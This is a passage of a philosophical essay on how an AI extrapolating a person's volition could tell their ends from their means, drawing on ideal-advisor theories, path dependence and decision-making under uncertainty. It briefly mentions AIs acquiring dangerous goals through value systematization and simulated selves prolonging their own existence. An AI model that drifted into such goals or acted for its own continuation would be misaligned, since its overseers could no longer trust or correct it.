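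So we can't tell from carry-over alone whether cooperation has become an end, because under both explanations people would go on cooperating for a while after it stopped benefiting them. We need to know what they do once they fully understand that it no longer benefits them and have had time to adjust. Researchers run a similar test on animals when they spoil a food and see whether the animal still works for it.

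In *Experience with anonymous interactions reduces intuitive cooperation* (2018), McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues invited people to the laboratory twice. On the second visit, people gave less in tasks where giving couldn't benefit them, but cooperated as much as before in tasks where cooperating might. This suggests that some of the original giving was habit. In *Would you behave cooperatively if nobody was watching?* (Springer Nature Communities), one of the researchers asks whether the people who kept giving valued generosity more or were just slower to learn.

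More visits could show whether Omar's giving is a habit or an end. Suppose he gives away 25 per cent at his first visit, 15 at his second and 5 at his third, then stops. If he looks at the record and wishes he had kept the money, his giving was probably a habit. If he instead settles at 15 per cent for twenty visits, can explain exactly why giving brings him nothing, and turns down a chance to slip away like the people who took $9, it is probably an end. If his giving declined and he regretted the decline, the result would be harder to interpret, because repetition might only have dulled his response, as it did the nurse's.

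The same test should apply to selfishness. People who had played the short games kept defecting afterwards, and someone from a place where everyone cheats may keep defecting for much longer. Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon found in 2011 that Africans whose ancestors came from the areas hit hardest by the slave trade trust other people less today. An AI should not assume that such a person values suspicion for its own sake. It could show a simulated copy of him that the people around him now keep their word, and give the copy time to believe it.

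### Virtues that work better as ends

A person may have practical reasons to treat a virtue as an end. The LessWrong post *On Terminal Goals and Virtue Ethics* describes someone who wants to be loyal but can't name any terminal goals when friends ask, because she thinks about what sort of person to become rather than what results to bring about. When she is too rushed or tired to work out the consequences, thinking of herself as loyal helps her decide what to do. But she has also stayed in jobs and friendships out of loyalty when they may not have been the best use of her time.

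One reader summed up the case for this approach as "Good people are consequentialists, but virtue ethics is what works". He meant that we should judge ways of thinking by their results, and that people get better results by cultivating virtues than by calculating the consequences each time. Another reader helped a friend move heavy furniture, even though he thought the friend was a hopeless scrounger, because he wanted to keep up his habit of helping friends.

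For this second reader, helping was plainly a means. If an AI could have kept his habit strong without his helping with the furniture, he would presumably have stayed at home. It is harder to say whether the loyal woman wants loyalty itself or only the steadiness it gives her. Suppose her present job is worth 4 to her and a new one is worth 7, but her loyalty adds 5 to the present job, so she stays. She has gained 2 by staying if she wants to be loyal for its own sake, but lost 3 if her loyalty is only a way to make good decisions quickly.

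Her loyalty was still useful if it usually stopped her from leaving good jobs after a bad week. It harms her when circumstances change and she can't easily switch it off, but a loyalty that gave way whenever leaving looked attractive would not have steadied her. An AI could remove the original reason for her loyalty by working out the consequences of each choice for her, and then ask whether she would like to be less loyal. She might be relieved to leave the job and still refuse to become someone who drops her friends when better company comes along. She would then see a weaker sense of loyalty as a drawback of leaving, along with sending out applications and having awkward conversations.

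### Growing up in company

The clause "had grown up farther together" matters especially for values like honesty, fairness and promise-keeping. Yudkowsky says the AI should not extrapolate the person you would become "if you made your decisions alone in a padded cell". People influence one another in real life, so ignoring this influence would make the prediction less accurate. He also wants to include the social forces that make people nicer. The AI could leave out other influences, such as the race to produce the most appealing trashy television. He admits that nobody can fully predict social life, but thinks the same is true of a single person's volition, so the AI would have to estimate how uncertain its results are.

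If the AI let a simulated Omar reflect alone for a thousand years, he could learn many facts about honesty without having anyone to be honest with. Nobody would thank him for keeping a promise or complain that he had taken too much, and people often discover they have been unfair only because somebody tells them. His wish to be fair might also fade from disuse, as giving faded after a single visit to an anonymous laboratory. If the AI then reported that Omar didn't value fairness, it would be describing an effect of his isolation.

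Putting other people into the simulation creates a different problem, because Omar may then be honest only to keep their good opinion. The AI could first let him grow up among others, experiencing thanks, quarrels and broken promises, and then ask what he would do if nobody could reward or punish him. It would also have to tell him that nobody could, because otherwise he might stay honest out of caution.

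Being with other people doesn't always make someone nicer, however. Peysakhovich and Rand's participants all spent 20 minutes with others, yet those who played short games were less generous afterwards than those who played long ones. The AI would therefore have to decide how often the simulated people meet and what they can gain by cheating one another. If it made them so secure that they never needed anyone else, they might have little chance to learn to trust one another.

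## Does the result depend on how the reflection is run?

How often the simulated people meet is one of many choices an AI would have to make before it let anyone reflect. If these choices hardly affected the outcome, the AI might not need to sort ends from means. It could give Fred the facts and time to think, ask what he wanted, and rely on him to drop the means that no longer served him.

But reflection removes only the means that don't work. Once Fred knows where the diamond is, he wants box B instead of box A, but box B is still only a means. His answer doesn't show that he would be just as happy to get the diamond by post. The AI could ask him again about every change it considered making, but Yudkowsky described a different plan in a 2012 discussion on LessWrong. An accurate model of a thirsty man who mistakes bleach for water will predict that he drinks the bleach. The AI would first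 have to separate the man's ends from his beliefs. It could then replace the beliefs in the model with its own, run the model again and bring him water.

### From Sidgwick to Railton

Philosophers were imagining improved versions of people long before CEV. In 1874, Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's future good is what he would want now if he accurately foresaw the consequences of everything he could do. Don Loeb illustrates the idea's appeal in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), where he observes that he would be less tempted to leave philosophy and become a lifeguard if he learned that lifeguards earn less than philosophers. Brandt's test, in which a person repeatedly pictures the relevant facts, belongs to the same tradition.

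Asking what a fully informed version of a person would want gives the wrong answer about some means. A woman who wants to see a film has good reason to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her already knows, so she wouldn't want to look it up. In 1986, Peter Railton proposed asking instead what the informed self would want the ordinary self to want. This makes the informed self an adviser, and Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, called such theories "Ideal Advisor" theories.

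Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that such an adviser can't want Fred to want something that would be irrational for him to want. Without evidence that the diamond is in box B, Fred has no reason to prefer that box. The adviser's recommendations therefore depend on what she could reliably tell him. An AI has more freedom because it can give Fred box B without first changing his mind.

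CEV also differs from ideal advisor theories in its purpose. Those theories usually define what is good for a person, so a single clearly wrong answer counts against them. CEV is a procedure by which an AI could find out what to do, and it can be useful even if only roughly right. Yudkowsky compared the problem to programming a computer to play chess. Telling the program to make "good moves", meaning wise ones that leave no regrets, doesn't help. The programmer has to specify what counts as winning, and the program can then search for moves that lead there. Yudkowsky was interested in ideal advisors because adding knowledge and thinking time sounded like something a computer could approximate.

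In 2005, the philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who defines the good by a person's wishes should want to improve the person first. We keep a watch's battery charged so that the watch shows the right time, and the right time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't make the watch wrong. This objection has less force against CEV if Fred already has ends that don't depend on his false beliefs, because the extrapolation can then get those ends right or wrong. If he has no such ends, the reflection partly creates the ends we attribute to him.

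### Too many Freds

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that full information can't provide a workable standard of a person's good. In the 2012 discussion, Muehlhauser and a co-author asked whether four of Sobel's objections also apply to individual extrapolation.

A person's outlook changes over time, so Fred at 30 and Fred at 60 would have different informed selves, who might give conflicting advice. Muehlhauser and his co-author suggested adapting Bostrom's parliament to a single person. The AI would simulate many Freds, starting at different ages and developing along different paths, and let some of them vote and trade. Yudkowsky replied that he had planned for a spread of possible results since 2004, and that the only limit on the number of voices was what the hardware could run.

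This deals with the number of Freds but not with how much weight each should get. A reader asked why a parliament should be acceptable for one person's selves if it isn't a final answer for different people. Another worried that the simulated Freds might keep debating to prolong their existence. If the younger Freds want wealth as an end and the older ones want it only as a means, a vote could settle how much wealth Fred gets without settling whether he values it as an end or a means.

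Sobel also argues that we can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can spoil our judgment of another. To become fully informed, Fred might have to live as a monk, forget that life, live as a gambler, and then recover both sets of memories. Sobel objects that Fred, suddenly remembering both lives, might be unable to judge either, because he would see them differently from how the monk and the gambler did. The process might also drive him mad.

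In the parliament, each Fred leads only one life, so nobody needs amnesia. But no member has the experience to compare all the lives, and if most of the lives lead to madness, most members chosen at random will be mad.

Yudkowsky doubted that the person who has lived a life is always its best judge. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he didn't want that to count as a reason to give it to him. He wanted his present values to judge the experiences he might have. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Krister Bykvist takes nearly the opposite view, that what counts is how you feel about your life while you are leading it.

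Each view handles poorly the cases that best support the other. Under Bykvist's standard alone, becoming a contented heroin addict seems acceptable. Yudkowsky's standard might keep a man in the city because he now despises the country, even though he would love living there. Knowing the man's ends would help. If he wants contentment and dislikes the country only because he expects to be miserable there, his present ends favour moving. They may still rule out heroin if he also wants not to be controlled by a craving.

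Sobel's last objection is that an ideal adviser might find Fred's ordinary life so poor compared with her own that she would advise him to die. Yudkowsky traced this to the human tendency to feel losses about twice as strongly as gains. Suppose the adviser's life is worth 100, Fred's is worth 10 and death is worth 0. Fred's life would be a loss of 90 for her, which feels like −180. If she compares that with death's 0, she will recommend death. But if she measures both from her own life, death is a loss of 100, which feels like −200, so she should still prefer Fred's life. Yudkowsky's remedy is to convert such feelings into values for outcomes before asking for advice, so that Fred's life counts as 10 and death as 0. Another reader thought that an adviser who pitied Fred should instead recommend raising him to her level, though that would be good advice only if Fred wanted it.

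### Advisers we might not listen to

Rosati argued that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about, and that an ideal adviser may care about different things. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, describes its example of a person who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how this makes the friends feel, the adviser has to empathise with them. If the person herself lacks empathy, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover would.

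Beaulieu (1997) replied in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are among her motives. If the tactless woman would like to be kinder, the adviser speaks for something she already cares about. CEV's clause "were more the people we wished we were" relies on the same idea. If she has no such wish, the AI can still use the adviser's knowledge of her friends' feelings to predict what will happen, but it has no reason to add the adviser's concern for those feelings to the woman's own ends.

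Rosati also doubted that an ideal adviser could exist. Choosing liquorice ice cream over peach leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of deliberate obtuseness also means choosing which feelings to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she would have no character of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati showed only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He adds that her arguments don't apply to an adviser who knows only as much as the person being advised could know.

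### The same two facts in a different order

Suppose Clara never met her grandmother and is about to learn two facts about her, that she was a fine cellist and that she deserted her children.

If Clara hears about the music first, she takes up the cello to feel closer to her grandmother, and over years of practice she comes to love playing. When she then learns about the desertion, she no longer wants to feel close to her grandmother, but she keeps playing. If she hears about the desertion first, she wants nothing to do with her grandmother. Learning later that her grandmother played the cello puts her off the instrument, and she never tries it.

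Both Claras end up knowing the same two facts, and neither has reasoned badly, but only one of them values playing the cello as an end. This is path dependence, meaning that a reflection's outcome depends on the order in which information and changes arrive.

The first Clara does know what it's like to play, and the second doesn't. The AI could give the second Clara lessons, but she would have the deserter in mind and might dislike them. More experience might lead the two Claras to agree, but it doesn't have to. Telling Clara both facts at once wouldn't remove the problem either, because that is a third way to run the reflection and might give a third result.

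The way someone presents a choice can also change the result. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Stuart Armstrong imagines a man who has never thought about liposuction. The man will oppose it if the first description he hears begins by saying that lazy people can use it to cheat, but favour it if the description begins by saying that efficient people can use it to optimise. Armstrong would have the AI average over many possible futures in which the man forms an opinion without undue influence. He admits that defining these futures is a critical problem he hasn't solved.

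Armstrong would also average over the orders in which the AI can consider a person's values when those values conflict. Suppose a man values self-discipline and an easy life, each with a weight of 1, and each value counts fully against the other. The AI lets the first value it considers keep its weight of 1, then subtracts that 1 from the second value's weight, leaving 0. Reversing the order swaps the two weights, so on average each value gets a weight of ½.

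Averaging prevents the AI from favouring whichever value it considered first. For the man, the result may be a sensible compromise. But neither version of Clara would have a half-strength wish to play the cello, so an AI that acted on the average would be following neither of them. It would have better grounds for acting on wishes that survive in both orders, such as a wish to belong to a family she can be proud of.

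### Ideal selves who disagree

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI, had long favoured the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealised version of them would value. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), he argued that this view often can't give a single authoritative answer. The view works well for simple mistakes, such as caring about the happiness of a puppy that is really an unconscious robot.

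Idealisation would also be easy for a machine with "maximise paperclips" written in one part of its program. Its makers could give it more knowledge and check that this instruction hadn't changed. Carlsmith assumes that humans have no such part. Our values are mixed up with our beliefs and habits. If we define somebody's values as whatever idealisation produces, we therefore can't check whether idealising that person has preserved their values.

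Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. It shows him its ideal world, where light bounces between tiny mirror-like machines. It can't explain to him what they are computing, except to say that it is a little like happiness. He could create that world or one full of happy puppies. The galaxy-sized mind may have seen something precious that he can't understand, or it may have lost touch with everything he cares about. Another way of giving him full information might produce an equally knowledgeable mind that wants something else.

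Carlsmith could use his present views about how to reflect to choose between these idealisations. But those views may also need improving, and they may not favour any one method. He concludes that he has to decide for himself which of his hypothetical selves to listen to, and that in doing so he partly creates his values.

One reader suggested taking small steps, each of which the previous self approves. A person might first remove the obvious obstacles to clear thinking, such as danger and destructive conflict, and then let the calmer self choose the next improvement. Carlsmith agreed that this was useful. The reader conceded that the hard questions about which idealisation is best would return after the obvious improvements.

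Some questions may also have no exact answer, just as no exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else. An AI could accept this and still learn something from the idealisations that Fred considers reasonable. If every resulting version of Fred wants his daughter to live, the AI doesn't need to decide which version has the most authority. If they disagree about whether he should become a monk, the AI has a good reason to leave that decision to him.

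### When many ends become few

Reflection may also change how many ends a person has. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes a process in which an agent learns to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Ngo is mainly concerned that AIs could acquire dangerous goals this way, but people do something similar. Omar dislikes lying, keeps his promises and helps his neighbours. He might come to see all three as ways of making people happier.

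This would turn his ends into means. He had promised a dying friend that he would scatter her ashes on a distant hill. If keeping promises matters only because it makes people happier, and keeping this one will make nobody happier, he has no reason to go.

The AI could test whether Omar has discovered what he valued or replaced it by asking a simulated copy of him about the ashes before the copy has thought of the principle. If the copy already thinks that a promise doesn't matter when keeping it benefits nobody, the principle describes Omar well. If the copy would make the journey, the principle leaves out something Omar wants. His wish to keep this promise isn't an error just because a simpler principle fits the rest of his values, even though a scientist whose simple law fits 19 measurements out of 20 may suspect an error in the last one.

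Omar might still prefer the principle after seeing what he would lose by adopting it. Perhaps he wants a single standard for all his choices and is willing to give up some promises for it. The AI should then respect the change, although it would be a replacement. Some change may also be unavoidable, because he may never have had a view about what to do when honesty and kindness conflict.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith gave this kind of unification a large role in reasoning about what to want. He argued that people can rationally acquire a general desire because it makes sense of their more specific ones. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith says his earlier answer to whether reason can criticise intrinsic desires was wrong, and he looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

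A person can pursue a broad goal without having unified their values. A man who loves his wife and daughter may campaign for clean air throughout the city because they breathe it. If he loses interest after they move away, the city's clean air was only a means to their well-being. An AI that took his campaign as evidence of a general love of humanity would have misunderstood him.

People's values can also become more coherent because they lose some of what they cared about. C. Thi Nguyen's *Value Capture* describes people who adopt an institution's metrics as their own values. For example, a student who loved history may end up wanting only high marks. Institutions need measures that are easy to apply on a large scale, so the measures leave out much that is subtle or changeable. Someone who adopts them gets values that are clear, coherent and shared with others. If the AI judged reflection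 by how neatly a person's values fit together, it would count value capture as progress.

Armstrong warns that the more weight an AI gives to philosophical elegance, the more it risks losing important parts of what people value. He would settle for an "adequate" result that isn't disastrous by the person's current values and gives weight to everything they care about strongly. Some people who say they have a single principle may not have unified their values. One participant in the discussion of Ngo's post suspected that many self-described strict utilitarians have a verbal part of the mind that conflicts with the other parts and sometimes suppresses them. An AI that relied on such people's statements would miss the ends they were suppressing.

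### Only pleasure and pain?

A more extreme proposal on LessWrong is that pleasure and the absence of pain are everyone's only ends. On this view, a person really wants the best balance of pleasure over pain across their whole expected life, and everything else they want is a means to it. People accept pain now for more pleasure later. They make sacrifices for others because moral feelings can be very rewarding. Addicts harm themselves because their behaviour is a faulty approximation of what they want.

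If this were true, the AI would have very little sorting to do. But the proposal explains apparent exceptions with whatever assumption is convenient. It assumes a hidden reward when somebody gives up her own welfare for a friend, but can assume a mistake when an addict gives up his for a drug.

Suppose the mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck would otherwise have had 30 more years, and she lives for one second after deciding to save him. For the pleasure of saving him to make up for those years, that second would have to be nearly a billion times as pleasant as an ordinary one. Someone who believes pleasure and pain are her only ends could answer that she expects life without her son to be worse than death. The AI could test this by offering a simulated copy of her a pill that would erase her grief and every memory of him. If pleasure and pain were her only ends, she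 should take the pill and let him die, but most mothers would surely refuse.

People who accept a theory such as hedonism after reflection may be relying on a factual claim about themselves. If Fred becomes a hedonist because an argument persuaded him that he had only ever wanted pleasure, the AI should check whether that was true. If it wasn't, his new view rests on a false belief, and the "knew more" condition is a reason to correct it. But if he knows that he used to want other things and has decided to give them up, he has changed his ends deliberately.

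### Wishes about one's own beliefs

Armstrong has also described wishes that fit poorly into a model with only a reward function and a planner. In one example, a religious man wants to keep his faith. He avoids sceptical arguments, but he is sure that his god would protect him from doubt if he examined them. He says no when asked whether he wants to doubt his god, and yes when asked whether he wants to learn the truth. If his god doesn't exist, these amount to the same question, and an AI can't give him both things he asks for.

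Sorting his ends from his means may help. He may want to keep believing only because he would otherwise lose his friends. Armstrong thinks that once an AI has identified a wish to belong to a group, it can often treat the beliefs and habits the group demands as means. It could then help the man keep his friends whatever he came to believe. If he wants the faith for its own sake, the AI could still work out, without telling him, what he would conclude. But if it then ran his life by those conclusions, it would override his wish to live by his faith.

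An AI also shouldn't always bring people's feelings into line with their beliefs. Armstrong gives the example of someone who knows that roller coasters are safe but rides them for the feeling of danger. Removing the feeling would make her reactions more accurate but spoil the ride. People also care how they arrive at a situation, and a man may resent being manipulated into a job he would gladly have chosen. Some would reject the AI's account of their values because they don't want anyone to tell them what they value. Armstrong isn't sure how to handle such people, but if they would object equally to every account, their objection gives the AI no reason to prefer one over another.

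### Acting in doubt

An AI may have to act before it knows whether a person values something as an end or only as a means. Suppose Fred writes his history of bus shelters by hand. The AI assigns a 30 per cent chance to handwriting being an end worth 10 to him, and a 70 per cent chance to it being only a means that the AI could replace. Letting him continue loses time worth 2. Handwriting is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average, which is 1 more than the lost time, so the AI should let him continue. If it acted only on the more likely classification, it would replace the handwriting.

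The answer changes if keeping a false end does a lot of harm. Conflation can be disastrous, as it was for the agent that stayed in the middle state and never reached its goal. Suppose that if handwriting is only a means, protecting it as an end would cause a further loss of 5, because Fred would never finish the book. The average result of keeping it is then

0.3 × 10 − 2 − 0.7 × 5 = −2.5

The AI would now need to be at least 47 per cent sure that handwriting is an end before keeping it, up from 20 per cent. If the further loss were 50, the threshold would be about 87 per cent.

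The AI could also keep handwriting for a trial period to find out more. Suppose the trial reduces total value by 1 and reveals the answer. There is a 30 per cent chance that the AI will then keep handwriting, with a net value of 8, and otherwise it will drop it. The trial has an expected value of 0.3 × 8 − 1 = 1.4, which is higher than that of keeping handwriting permanently or dropping it now.

But a trial can't reveal an answer if there isn't one. Suppose Clara comes to love the cello in 30 per cent of the AI's simulations, and only in those where she hears about the music first. The AI could have raised the figure to 60 per cent by doubling the share of simulations that start that way. The figure would then reflect how the AI chose to run the reflection, and using it as a probability in the calculation would hide that choice.

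In 2004, Yudkowsky wanted the procedure to require more support for approving an action than for blocking one. He was writing mainly about agreement among many people, but we can apply the rule to one person's doubtful ends. Taking Fred's pen away would be an intervention, so even a modest chance that he would object should make the AI hesitate. But the rule doesn't mean that the AI should treat every doubtful wish as an end. Injecting the healthy sister because her brother might value penicillin for its own sake would also be an intervention, and a 30 per cent chance that he does is a poor reason for it, even if the averages favoured the injection.

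This caution is a drawback when doing nothing is dangerous. The man about to drink bleach needs somebody to stop him, but the AI can do that without first settling which of his wishes are ends, because nearly all of them require him to be alive.
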